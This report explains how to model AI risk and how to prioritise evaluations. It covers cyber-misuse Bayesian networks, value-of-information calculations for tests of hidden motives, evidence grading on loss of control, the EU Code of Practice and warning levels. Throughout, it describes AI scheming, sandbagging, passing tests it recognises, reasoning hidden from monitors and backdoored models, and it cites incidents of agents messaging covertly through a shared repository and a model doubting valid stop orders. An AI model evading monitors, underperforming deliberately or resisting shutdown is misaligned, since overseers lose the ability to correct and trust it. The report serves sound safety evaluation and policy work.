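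## How can a map decide which evaluations and research come first?

Evaluators have time for only a few of the experiments that a causal map suggests, so they need to know which they would learn the most from. A map without numbers can help, but numbers let them compare one test with another. The most detailed quantitative maps so far cover cyberattacks by criminals and spies who use AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes nine of these maps, which the AI risk organisation SaferAI built with outside experts.

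### How numbers get onto a map

Each of the nine maps covers one kind of attack, from an amateur's phishing emails to espionage by the most capable states. It estimates how much money victims lose in a year:

annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

AI can raise any of these four factors. For example, it might help a gang attack more companies without making any single attack more likely to succeed.

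An attack's chance of success depends on a series of steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 kinds of move that hackers make, such as getting into a network or moving between its computers. Murray and colleagues mostly include a step only if failing at it would end the attack, so the steps combine by AND and their probabilities multiply. Small improvements at every step can therefore greatly increase the overall chance of success. For example, raising the chance at each of five steps from 80% to 90% raises the overall chance from 33% to 59%. If an attacker can try two independent methods at one step, the methods combine by OR. Methods that work 60% and 50% of the time give a combined chance of 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 80%.

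The researchers put all this into a *Bayesian network*, a diagram without loops in which the probabilities at each node depend on the nodes with arrows into it. At the top are an AI model's scores on two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench has 40 real security flaws for which companies had offered rewards. The chance of a successful attack is then

P(success) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × P(s₃ | s₂, B) × …

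where sᵢ means that step i succeeds and B is the score on whichever benchmark is more relevant to that step. Someone who enters a new model's scores gets a new estimate of the losses.

The arrows that leave the benchmark scores aren't causal. Training a model on the benchmark's answers would raise its score without making it more useful to criminals. The score is evidence of an ability, so the forecast depends on how well the score measures that ability.

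The researchers also needed a baseline, the risk if AI gave attackers no help. They took it from police and industry reports, past cases and the advice of a specialist who reviewed each map. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested whether a reviewer would simply accept the numbers on the page. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three.

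### From a test score to a probability

Nobody has good data on how much an AI model with a given benchmark score helps a criminal, so the researchers asked experts. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier two-hour online workshop where they tried this. They asked how likely a cybercrime group was to create malware and deploy it successfully against a large company. Professional forecasters had put the chance at 25% without AI.

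For each of five Cybench exercises, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that exercise were the hardest its AI could solve. The fastest human team had taken 7 minutes on the easiest exercise and five and a half hours on the hardest. The experts' estimates were 30–35% for the models of early 2025 and 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest exercises.

The range is wide mainly because the experts worked in two groups that reached different conclusions. On the fourth exercise, the three remaining members of one group averaged 58%, and the two remaining members of the other averaged 33%. The first group thought that many gangs have little technical skill, so an AI that solved hard puzzles would help them a lot. The second thought that real malware work is much messier than solving separate puzzles, and that few criminals know how to get the best results from an AI.

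Five people are too few for the averages to mean much, but the reason the groups disagreed is useful. Both saw the same exercises but disagreed about what solving them implies for a real attack. Murray and colleagues conclude that building more exercises of this kind won't help. A study that gave an AI to some people but not others and compared their performance on realistic tasks would provide direct evidence on this question.

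For the December maps, nine experts spent much longer on a single scenario, in which a gang locks a small company's files and demands a ransom. The scenario had ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so each expert had to make 50 estimates, each with a lowest and highest plausible value. They then discussed the results and estimated again. This took too long to repeat for every map, so for the other eight the researchers asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five invented experts.

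The language model also estimated the ransom scenario, and its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the model's. No record of actual losses exists to show which estimates were closer.

Human experts have their own biases. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, a companion paper from 2025, warns that they may give too much weight to recent, widely reported failures. Experts asked about loss of control just after the Hugging Face break-in would probably have given that incident too much weight.

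### What the cyber maps found

To combine the estimates, a program picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times gives a spread of possible losses. The AI of October 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, and the proportional increase was largest for amateur phishing. An AI that could solve everything in both benchmarks would raise losses further.

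In the other two scenarios, ransom attacks on large companies and espionage by states, the AI of the time appeared to reduce losses. The language model's estimates were based on reasoning that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Its ranges were also too narrow, which left out some of the rare and very expensive attacks that raise the average. At least part of the reduction is therefore probably an artefact of the estimates.

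Murray and colleagues rightly advise against using their exact figures for decisions. Multiplying ten factors compounds small errors, so an expert who overestimated each factor by 20% would overestimate the annual loss about sixfold. The "current" AI in these maps is also more than a year old.

Even so, a numbered map can show which part of a problem matters most. Suppose that AI doubles the number of attackers and makes each attack 1.5 times as likely to succeed, so that losses triple. Because the factors multiply, their shares of the increase are proportional to their logarithms:

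- more attackers: log 2 / log 3 ≈ 63%
- better attacks: log 1.5 / log 3 ≈ 37%

When the researchers did this calculation for their own maps, no factor stood out across the nine scenarios, and the four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty. Among the attack steps, AI helped most with getting in, running malicious code and doing the final damage, but this also varied a lot. The results therefore don't identify a single most important thing to study in cyber misuse, though a company worried about one kind of attack could use the map for that attack.

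Misuse is also easier to map than loss of control. Criminals were extorting companies long before AI could help them, so analysts know the usual steps and roughly how often they work. They can also take the attacker's motive for granted. Loss of control has no such history to use as a baseline, and analysts have to estimate the model's motive as part of the map.

The AI may also find a route that isn't on the map. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) compare assessing AI risk to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. They recommend estimating likelihood and severity only within broad bands, such as a factor of ten, when there is so little history to go on.

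### Test first for what the harm requires

Some priorities need only a rough map. If harm can't happen without a certain ability, evaluators should test for that ability early, because its absence settles the matter. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, use this idea to argue that a model is safe. They split the risk into three parts:

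P(harm from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(harm | will scheme)

If any of the three is close to zero, the total is too. If a developer can show that a model is unable to scheme, they don't need to know its goals. This is called an *inability argument*. In a second version, the developer accepts that the model might scheme but argues that it lacks the skills to do serious damage, for example by hacking or sabotaging research.

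To make either argument properly, evaluators would draw a map of the relevant abilities, write tests for each, and combine the results into one probability. Balesni and colleagues say that evaluators usually don't draw the map. This makes it easy to overlook what the argument assumes: that evaluators have identified every relevant ability, that the tests cover all of these abilities and resemble real use, and that the model performed as well as it could on them.

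The argument also fails if a model can cause harm without the missing ability. For example, researchers have trained a model to insert security flaws into code under certain conditions. A model like that could do damage without being able to come up with the plan itself, because someone else already had. If it failed a test of scheming ability, that would rule out only the routes to harm that require scheming.

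Another difficulty is that most abilities come in degrees, so someone has to decide what level is low enough. *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds* (Duvenaud, 2024) describes a team at Anthropic that tried to set thresholds for combinations of abilities such as hacking, planning and social engineering. After months of work, the team felt it could not defend those thresholds. It instead tested for whole acts of sabotage, with an overseer checking the model's work. It then estimated what would happen over hundreds of thousands of uses in a year and worked backwards from that estimate to a threshold.

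When harm requires several abilities, evaluators can stop as soon as they find one that is missing. The cheapest order on average is to start with the lowest value of

cost of the test / probability that the ability is missing

Suppose a test of situational awareness takes one week and the model has a 10% chance of lacking it, while a test of self-replication takes three weeks and the model has a 50% chance of lacking that. The ratios of time to probability are 10 and 6, so the self-replication test should come first, even though it takes longer. That order takes 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5 weeks on average, and the reverse takes 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. The rule assumes that the tests never err and that the abilities vary independently.

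Testing for a required ability is less useful once most models have it. According to miclchen's *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, METR relied mainly on an inability argument when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The model had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 40 minutes, well short of what it would need to replicate on its own. Such arguments get harder to make as models improve.

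### Study what many routes share

If one ability is part of several routes to harm, a single study of it can inform estimates for all of them, and a single safeguard might block them all. In 2024, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each published a list of abilities that would let a model act dangerously on its own. All three lists, which Pistillo and Stix (2024) summarise in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, include some form of acquiring resources and some form of the model making or maintaining copies of itself. These two abilities are good candidates for shared research.

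But counting routes isn't enough, because some are much more likely than others. An ability needed for three routes, each with a 1% chance of leading to harm, matters less than one needed for a single route with a 6% chance. If these probabilities are unknown, the count is a reasonable starting point.

Some nodes also affect whether tests of other nodes can be trusted. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, could make many capability results wrong at once. Balesni and colleagues suggest that evaluators could show that the model can't sandbag, watch its reasoning for signs of sandbagging, or train it on examples of excellent performance so that it can't easily pretend to be bad at the task.

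The second method works only if evaluators can see the model's reasoning. Balesni and colleagues distinguish scheming that a monitor can easily read in the model's output, scheming that the model disguises there, and scheming that never appears in the output. They thought that no method available in 2024 could show that a monitor works against the last kind. Evaluators should therefore find out early whether a model can scheme without writing anything down, because this affects how far they can trust their monitoring of every other test.

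The first method is circular when a test measures the abilities that sandbagging requires. The claim that the model is unable to sandbag would then depend on the test's own result, so the evaluator needs other evidence that the model did its best.

### Test early what gives the most warning

Pistillo and Stix arrange the precursors of a dangerous ability in zones by how close each is to that ability. As an analogy, they describe a burglar who needs to know how to pick locks to rob a vault, and needs good hand-eye coordination to pick locks.

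In Pistillo and Stix's example for scheming, the first zone contains a model that can reason about itself and achieve goals. In later zones, the model realises that people oversee it, works out that they would stop it if they discovered its goal, and begins to lie about its goals in tests. At the far end, it can cheat on evaluations without anyone noticing. Pistillo and Stix mean the example only as an illustration and say that a fuller version should be a network with arrows between the abilities.

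They want developers to tell government AI safety institutes about each ability when they first find it, before release. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) adds that companies could use the zones as tripwires, so that reaching one would require stronger safeguards.

Testing for abilities in an earlier zone gives more warning but a weaker signal, because many models with those abilities never develop the dangerous one. Suppose that a company needs six months to build a safeguard. Ability X usually appears 18 months before the dangerous ability, but only a quarter of models with X develop the dangerous ability in that time. Ability Y appears three months before it, and nine out of ten models with Y go on to develop it. Y is the better predictor, but it appears too late for the company to finish the safeguard. The company should test for X and accept that three out of four alarms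 will be false, provided that starting work on the safeguard is cheap.

Early warning also depends on how often evaluators test and whether their tests work. Balesni and colleagues suggest testing at regular steps in general capability, since a model that improves a lot between two tests may pass through several zones at once. Apollo Research's own tests of precursors to scheming mostly did not work.

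The zones for scheming would have been most useful a few years ago. GPT-6 Astra can already underperform undetected, which belongs in one of the late zones, so testing it for the abilities in earlier zones would give no warning. The method may still help with dangerous abilities that models are further from having.

### What a test is worth

These rules can conflict. The ability that harm requires may be one that nearly every model has, and the node on the most routes may be the hardest to measure. Murray and colleagues recommend spending assessment effort where it has the highest *value of information*. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines this as how much a signal could reduce the expected loss if someone made the best possible use of it:

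value of a test = expected loss without the test − expected loss with it

Here is an example with invented numbers. A model causes harm if it has both situational awareness (A) and a hidden motive (B). The developer thinks that A has a 90% probability, B has a 10% probability, and the two are independent. The developer can release the model now or delay it until the risk is gone. Harm counts as a loss of 100 units, and a delay counts as a loss of 5.

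Without a test, releasing the model has an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.1 × 100 = 9. Delaying has a loss of 5, so the developer delays.

Now suppose there is a perfect test of awareness:

- In 90% of cases, the model is aware. Releasing it would cost 0.1 × 100 = 10 on average, so the developer still delays, at a cost of 5.
- In the other 10%, the model is not aware. It can't cause this harm, so the developer releases it at no cost.

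The expected loss with the test is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the test is worth 5 − 4.5 = 0.5. This value is low because the test usually confirms what the developer already believed.

A perfect test of the hidden motive does much better:

- In 10% of cases, the model has the motive. Releasing it would cost 0.9 × 100 = 90 on average, so the developer delays, at a cost of 5.
- In the other 90%, the developer safely releases the model at no cost.

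The expected cost is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so the test of motive is worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5, nine times as much as the test of awareness. Harm requires both motive and awareness, but the test of motive is worth more because it is much more likely to show that a required property is missing.

Real tests of motive are not perfect, partly because models that recognise a test may behave better in it. Suppose that half of the models with both properties pass the test of motive, while those with the motive but no awareness always fail. Out of 1,000 models:

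- 900 have no hidden motive, and all of them pass.
- 90 have the motive and are aware. Of these, 45 pass and 45 fail.
- 10 have the motive but are not aware, and all of them fail.

A pass now lowers the chance of a hidden motive from 10% to 45/945, or 4.8%. Releasing a model that has passed causes an average loss of 4.8, just less than the loss of 5 from a delay, so the developer releases all 945. The 45 dangerous models among them cause a loss of 4,500, and delaying the 55 that failed adds 275. The total loss is 4,775, or 4.775 per model, so the value of the test is 5 − 4.775 = 0.225 per model.

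The flaw reduces the value of the motive test from 4.5 to 0.225, below the awareness test's 0.5. The awareness test now ranks higher, although the developer's beliefs about the model have not changed.

If 60% of the aware models with a hidden motive passed, a developer who released every model that passed would lose 5.63 per model, which is worse than delaying all of them. As *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* points out, information can't have a negative value for someone who uses it well, because they can always ignore it. A developer who knew about the flaw would ignore the test, making it worth nothing, while one who didn't know would be better off without it.

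### How much the guesses matter

The table repeats the calculation with one number changed at a time. The first two columns of figures give the value of each test on its own. The last two are for a developer that already has the flawed test of motive. They give the value it would gain by adding a perfect test of awareness and by completely repairing the test of motive.

| Change | Awareness test | Flawed motive test | Gain from adding awareness test | Gain from repairing motive test |
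|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 4.28 |
| A delay costs 6 instead of 5 | 0.60 | 1.17 | 0.06 | 4.23 |
| Hidden motive has a 5% chance | 0 | 2.11 | 0.03 | 2.14 |
| Hidden motive has a 20% chance | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 4.00 |
| 40% of aware models with the motive pass | 0.50 | 1.08 | 0.05 | 3.42 |

The ranking of the two tests is very sensitive to the guesses. Raising the harm assigned to a delay from 5 to 6, or lowering the pass rate from 50% to 40%, puts the flawed motive test back in first place. The awareness test has no value if the chance of a hidden motive is 5%, and the flawed motive test has none if that chance is 20%. Nobody can estimate the chance to within a factor of two. With the broad bands that Wisakanto and colleagues recommend, this map could not be used to decide which test to run first.

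The comparison between the last two columns is much more stable. In every row, repairing the motive test gains at least eight times as much as adding the awareness test. A partial repair would also be worthwhile. With the original numbers, reducing the share of dangerous models that pass the motive test from a half to a quarter would gain 2.14.

This depends on awareness being common. If only 10% of models were aware, adding a perfect awareness test would gain exactly as much as repairing the motive test. Evaluators may therefore have been right to concentrate on awareness tests when few models were aware, but doing so makes less sense now.

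The calculation also leaves out the cost of the tests. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) separates the cost of developing a test from the cost of running it, and argues that no single measure captures how informative a test is. A repair that takes years might be a worse investment than a simple new test that is ready next week.

It is also unclear how to repair a test of motive. The natural approach is to make it more realistic, especially in the situations that matter most, but that may not be enough. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Mythos Preview's suspicion of being tested rose sharply in scenarios about resisting shutdown and working with high autonomy. But Balesni and colleagues point out that a model could pass even a test it didn't recognise, either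 because it judged the opportunity too risky or because it rarely acted on its goal. The pass rate may also change once a model learns how evaluators test it. Kovařík and colleagues therefore recommend using game theory, which economists already apply to monitoring and testing, to check the arguments developers base on evaluations.

Researchers could begin by measuring how often dangerous models pass an existing test of motive. They could train several models to have a known hidden motive, give some of them information that would help them recognise tests, and count how many pass. In the example, the test is worth 4.5 if no test-aware models pass and nothing if more than about 53% do. Without a rough estimate of this pass rate, adding more tests of the same kind could waste effort.

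## Is the evidence good enough for regulators and developers to act on?

Regulators and developers have to make decisions before anyone has measured how well tests of motive work. Uuk and colleagues offer the most systematic account of what the research supports so far. They graded 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, and concluded that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence points towards it but has important weaknesses. The phrase describes the quality and direction of the evidence, so it does not mean that loss of control is unlikely.

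### How the studies were graded

Three of the researchers graded each study on three kinds of validity:

- *Construct validity* is whether the test measures the intended property and not something else, such as memory of published questions.
- *Content validity* is whether the test covers all the important parts of the property.
- *External validity* is whether the result would hold outside the test.

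Each grade was "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and a majority vote settled most disagreements. Some studies covered several properties and received a separate grade for each, so there were 25 assessments.

A single "insufficient" grade makes an assessment "speculative". Otherwise, two or more "reasonable" grades make the property "highly plausible", or "highly implausible" if the study found evidence against it. All other assessments rate the property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible". The overall verdict on a property depends on the quality of its assessments and on whether they mostly support it or count against it. If weak evidence is about evenly divided, the verdict is "speculative".

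The table shows the results. The last two columns come from a sensitivity analysis, which estimated the verdicts a stricter or more generous grader would have reached.

| Property | For | Against | Verdict | Stricter | More generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | 6 | 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Agency (acting and planning autonomously) | 3 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
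| Reward hacking | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning a goal that fits training but fails elsewhere) | 1 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 1 | 1 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
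| Situational awareness | 3 | 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |

No study received a "reasonable" grade for external validity, and the work on self-preservation shows why. Lynch and colleagues put 16 models in scenarios where a harmful act was the only way to preserve their goals. The models may have been solving the problem they were given rather than showing a general tendency to preserve themselves.

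Uuk and colleagues suspect that researchers can never responsibly run realistic tests of the most dangerous properties. A regulator who waits for such tests may therefore never act.

### How firm the verdicts are

Strategic deception is the only property that stays at least weakly plausible under all three grading standards. The choice of standard reverses the verdict only for situational awareness.

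All three graders agreed on 60% of their 75 grades. Chance could explain much of this agreement, because about 79% of all the individual grades were "proceed with caution". Three people who each picked that grade at random 79% of the time would all pick it about half the time (0.787³ ≈ 0.49). One standard measure of agreement, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, gives 0.24. Another, designed for lopsided grades like these, gives 0.67. But the graders rarely disagreed by more than one step.

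A single vote could have changed the verdict on situational awareness. The strongest evidence against situational awareness comes from the tests by Phuong and colleagues, the only study to receive two "reasonable" grades, each by two votes to one. If one grader had changed one of those "reasonable" votes to "caution", situational awareness would have had three weak assessments against it and two for it, plus a speculative one. Under the rules, the verdict could then have been "speculative".

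All three graders also rated construct validity "insufficient" for the study by Needham and colleagues, in which models distinguished tests from real use. The graders were concerned that the models might just have recognised public benchmarks.

The search for studies ended in August 2025, and the models studied date from mid-2025 or earlier. Newer models recognise tests more often, so the verdict on situational awareness is probably out of date. Evidence that models lack an ability generally goes out of date faster than evidence that they have it, because later models tend to be more capable.

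Uuk and colleagues did not combine the eight verdicts into an estimate for loss of control, because "no validated model specifies how they combine". They suggest, for example, that situational awareness may be a prerequisite for sandbagging and autonomous replication.

Without a rule for combining the properties, the individual verdicts suffer too. Uuk and colleagues say that a model must recognise an evaluation in order to deceive its evaluators about its goals or abilities. If this kind of deception (D) requires awareness (A), then

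P(A) ≥ P(D)

and nobody can consistently think the deception more likely than the awareness. Yet their verdict is more favourable to deception than to awareness. This isn't a strict contradiction, because the verdicts aren't probabilities and some deception, such as lying to a manager about a trade, doesn't require recognising a test. But on a map with an arrow from awareness to sandbagging, good evidence of sandbagging would also be evidence of awareness. Grading each property separately loses that information.

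### What the EU Code asks of developers

The European Union has already built rules around a list of such properties. The European Commission describes the EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, published in July 2025, as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter concerns only the providers of the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such providers.

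The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the English text. Companies that sign must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Code defines the last as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". For each risk, a company has to do the following:

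- **Identify the sources.** An appendix lists 14 capabilities, such as evading human oversight, and 10 propensities, such as "lawlessness". It also lists 13 affordances and other factors, such as access to tools and the level of human oversight.
- **Test the model.** Measure 3.2 requires evaluations of its "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects".
- **Model the risk.** Under Measure 3.3, companies build on scenarios and use "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods".
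- **Estimate the risk.** Measure 3.4 covers both the probability and the severity of harm, in numbers or in words.
- **Decide whether the risk is acceptable.** Measure 4.1 requires risk tiers that are "defined in terms of model capabilities, and may additionally incorporate model propensities".

Nothing in the chapter explicitly requires a company to test how two properties interact. The closest provision is the glossary's definition of a source of systemic risk as a factor that "alone or in combination with other factors might give rise to systemic risk". The glossary also defines risk modelling as "specifying pathways through which a systemic risk stemming from a model might materialise". A company would find it hard to describe a pathway to loss of control without mentioning several properties.

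But describing a combination is much easier than testing it. A company could write a scenario in which a model uses situational awareness to deceive its overseers, then test awareness and deception separately, and apparently satisfy the Code's wording. It could also define each of its risk tiers by a single capability. The Code's examples of good testing practice include "controlling for confounding variables" and "varying individual parts of model evaluations", but none involves varying two parts together to look for an interaction.

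The Code requires state-of-the-art methods, which it defines as going beyond best practice, so companies may have to test interactions once good methods exist. Choosing one item from each of the Code's three lists gives 14 × 10 × 13 = 1,820 combinations, so under a workable rule, companies would identify the combinations they consider most dangerous and explain why.

The Code's definitions would also make some interactions hard to test. Its definition of deception includes a model's "detecting that it is being evaluated and under-performing", so a company would have to separate evaluation awareness from deception before testing how the two interact.

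### Restricting access instead

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) argues that policymakers cannot yet base effective rules on capabilities and propensities, because researchers disagree about which ones are necessary for loss of control. For example, the *International AI Safety Report* includes persuasion and theory of mind among the relevant capabilities, while the EU Code's description of loss of control includes behaviours such as power-seeking.

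Researchers also disagree about what the capabilities consist of. Some think self-replication is a necessary part of the danger from models that spread and adapt on their own, and others do not. Google DeepMind first grouped deceptive alignment with other kinds of deception and persuasion, and made it a separate subject a year later.

There is also no agreement on how much of a capability is too much. Anthropic set one threshold for AI research at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Google DeepMind set one at a substantial acceleration of AI progress. A model could cross either threshold first, and neither company defined its threshold in terms of loss of control. Stix and colleagues add that thresholds for single capabilities usually leave out how capabilities combine.

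They therefore recommend acting on three things outside the model, whose initials give their *DAP framework* its name:

- *Deployment context* is the job the system does and the place where it does it. A system that transcribes old military documents is much less worrying than one that helps to select targets. Policymakers should check whether a malfunction could spread to other systems, especially in critical infrastructure, the military and AI research.
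- *Affordances* should be only those that the task requires, and developers should consider every action that each one makes possible before they grant it.
- *Permissions* are the actions that developers allow the system to take with its tools. For example, it might have access to a social media account but permission only to read posts, not to publish them.

Taking away a tool that the harm requires has the advantage of working regardless of how the model's capabilities affect one another, unless the model can get the tool back. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that more advanced systems might do this by persuasion or by getting around the restrictions.

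But choices about access also involve assumptions about ability. Listing "every action" that a tool makes possible requires some idea of what the model can do with it. The agents in the Hugging Face break-in used a shared software repository to exchange messages, and people who thought of the repository only as a source of software could easily have missed that use. Choosing AI research as a high-stakes setting likewise assumes that AI systems can do enough of it to matter.

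How much a company needs to know depends on the decision. It can remove a permission that the task doesn't require without estimating the risk. But suppose a permission is worth 1 unit to the company and its misuse would do 1,000 units of harm. Granting it makes sense only if the chance of misuse is below 1 in 1,000, and estimating that chance requires knowledge of the model's abilities and tendencies. The framework is therefore most useful for removing unnecessary access, and less useful for decisions about access that is both valuable and dangerous, where companies will feel the most pressure to take risks.

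### Starting from the controls

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, is a method that safety engineers developed for complex systems such as those in safety-critical industries. It starts by asking what people need to control and how that control could fail. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* adapts it to AI in four steps:

1. Decide which losses to prevent, and which states of the system could lead to them.
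2. Draw the control loop. In the simplest version, a person sends commands to a system containing AI and receives information about what it is doing.
3. Find the *unsafe control actions*. A command can be missing when it is necessary, given when it is unnecessary, given at the wrong time, or kept up for too long or too short a time.
4. Work out why each of these might happen.

With an emergency shutdown, for example, the operator might fail to order it, order it needlessly or too late, or restart the system too soon. The analyst asks about the model's properties only in the fourth step. A shutdown might fail because the model has a different goal and obeys only when obeying doesn't interfere with that goal. The analyst traces this to a combination of misalignment, agency and situational awareness.

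Other causes would never show up in a test of the model. The operator might depend on the system too much to turn it off, or relax safeguards after a lucky period without accidents. The system might also act faster than any person can respond. In one scenario, it claims that the person ordering it to stop is an impostor, which resembles Claude Opus 4.6's suspicion of valid stop orders in the SysAdmin study.

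The researchers arranged the causes in two tables. One lists the possible causes of each failure, for people who run a particular system, and the other lists the failures that each property of AI might produce, for policymakers. The researchers tried the method on a made-up case in which an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to find bomb threats in chat messages. They found it straightforward to use, although they had designed it themselves and the case was not real.

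The analysis covers only one simple control loop while a system is in operation. It leaves out training, AI systems that supervise other AI systems, and collusion between agents, so it would have missed much of what made the Hugging Face break-in possible. It also doesn't estimate how likely each failure is. The causes it lists are hypotheses to check, and nobody has tested the causal links between them.

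### Warning levels

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. Writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, they propose watching for seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. What they observe determines the warning level:

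| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators observed |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | Multiple incidents in real use, with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Fundamental failure of control, with ineffective corrections and harm at scale |

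Level 4 is unusual because its official-looking trigger includes a combination of properties, but it isn't clear whether all four of its conditions must hold or one is enough. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the institute identified five of its indicators across the 2026 incidents reported by OpenAI and Hugging Face, Anthropic and UK AISI, but assigned the incidents to Level 2. That makes sense if Level 4 also requires widespread incidents, or if no single case showed three indicators. If three indicators in one case are enough, the institute would need to explain why none of these cases qualified.

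Counting indicators is also a poor way to measure a combination, because some indicators overlap. If a model secretly copies itself to an outside server to avoid replacement, that one act could count as four indicators: scheming, deception, self-preservation and unauthorised acquisition of resources. Two acts that share no indicators might be more worrying but produce a lower count.

The levels are still useful for deciding when to intervene, and the institute's *An AI Loss of Control “Warning Shot”* offers them to policymakers for that purpose. Most of these levels rise only after something has gone wrong in real use, so precursor zones could in principle give an earlier warning.

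### What a regulator can do now

| Approach | Possible use now | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Grading the evidence | Choose which properties need better tests | No model of how properties combine, and no evidence after mid-2025 |
| EU Code | Ask companies for their risk scenarios and test results | No explicit duty to test interactions |
| DAP framework | Make companies justify each tool and permission in high-stakes uses | No way to judge when useful access is worth the risk |
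| STPA | Ask who can stop a system, how quickly, and what might prevent them | No probabilities, and only simple control loops |
| Warning levels | Agree in advance how to respond to each kind of incident | No clear rule for combining signs |

The evidence is good enough to justify removing unnecessary permissions, rehearsing shutdowns and reporting incidents. These measures need fairly few resources and would be worthwhile even if several arrows in the causal maps turned out to be wrong. Uuk and colleagues also favour incident reporting, along with more realistic tests and independent evaluators. They warn that people should respond to weak evidence by looking for better evidence rather than dismissing the risk.

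A legal limit on a combination of properties, such as a maximum score for persuasion in any model with a certain level of situational awareness, would need much better evidence. The regulator would have to know that the two properties interact, that the tests measure them properly, and roughly where the danger begins. No study has established all three for any pair of properties.

However, the European Commission could start collecting that evidence through the Code. Measure 7.3 requires companies to report the results of their risk modelling and all relevant tests to the EU's AI Office. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission's powers to demand information and access to models were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The Commission could ask each company which combinations its scenarios depend on, which of those it has tested in a single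 model, and why it left out the rest.
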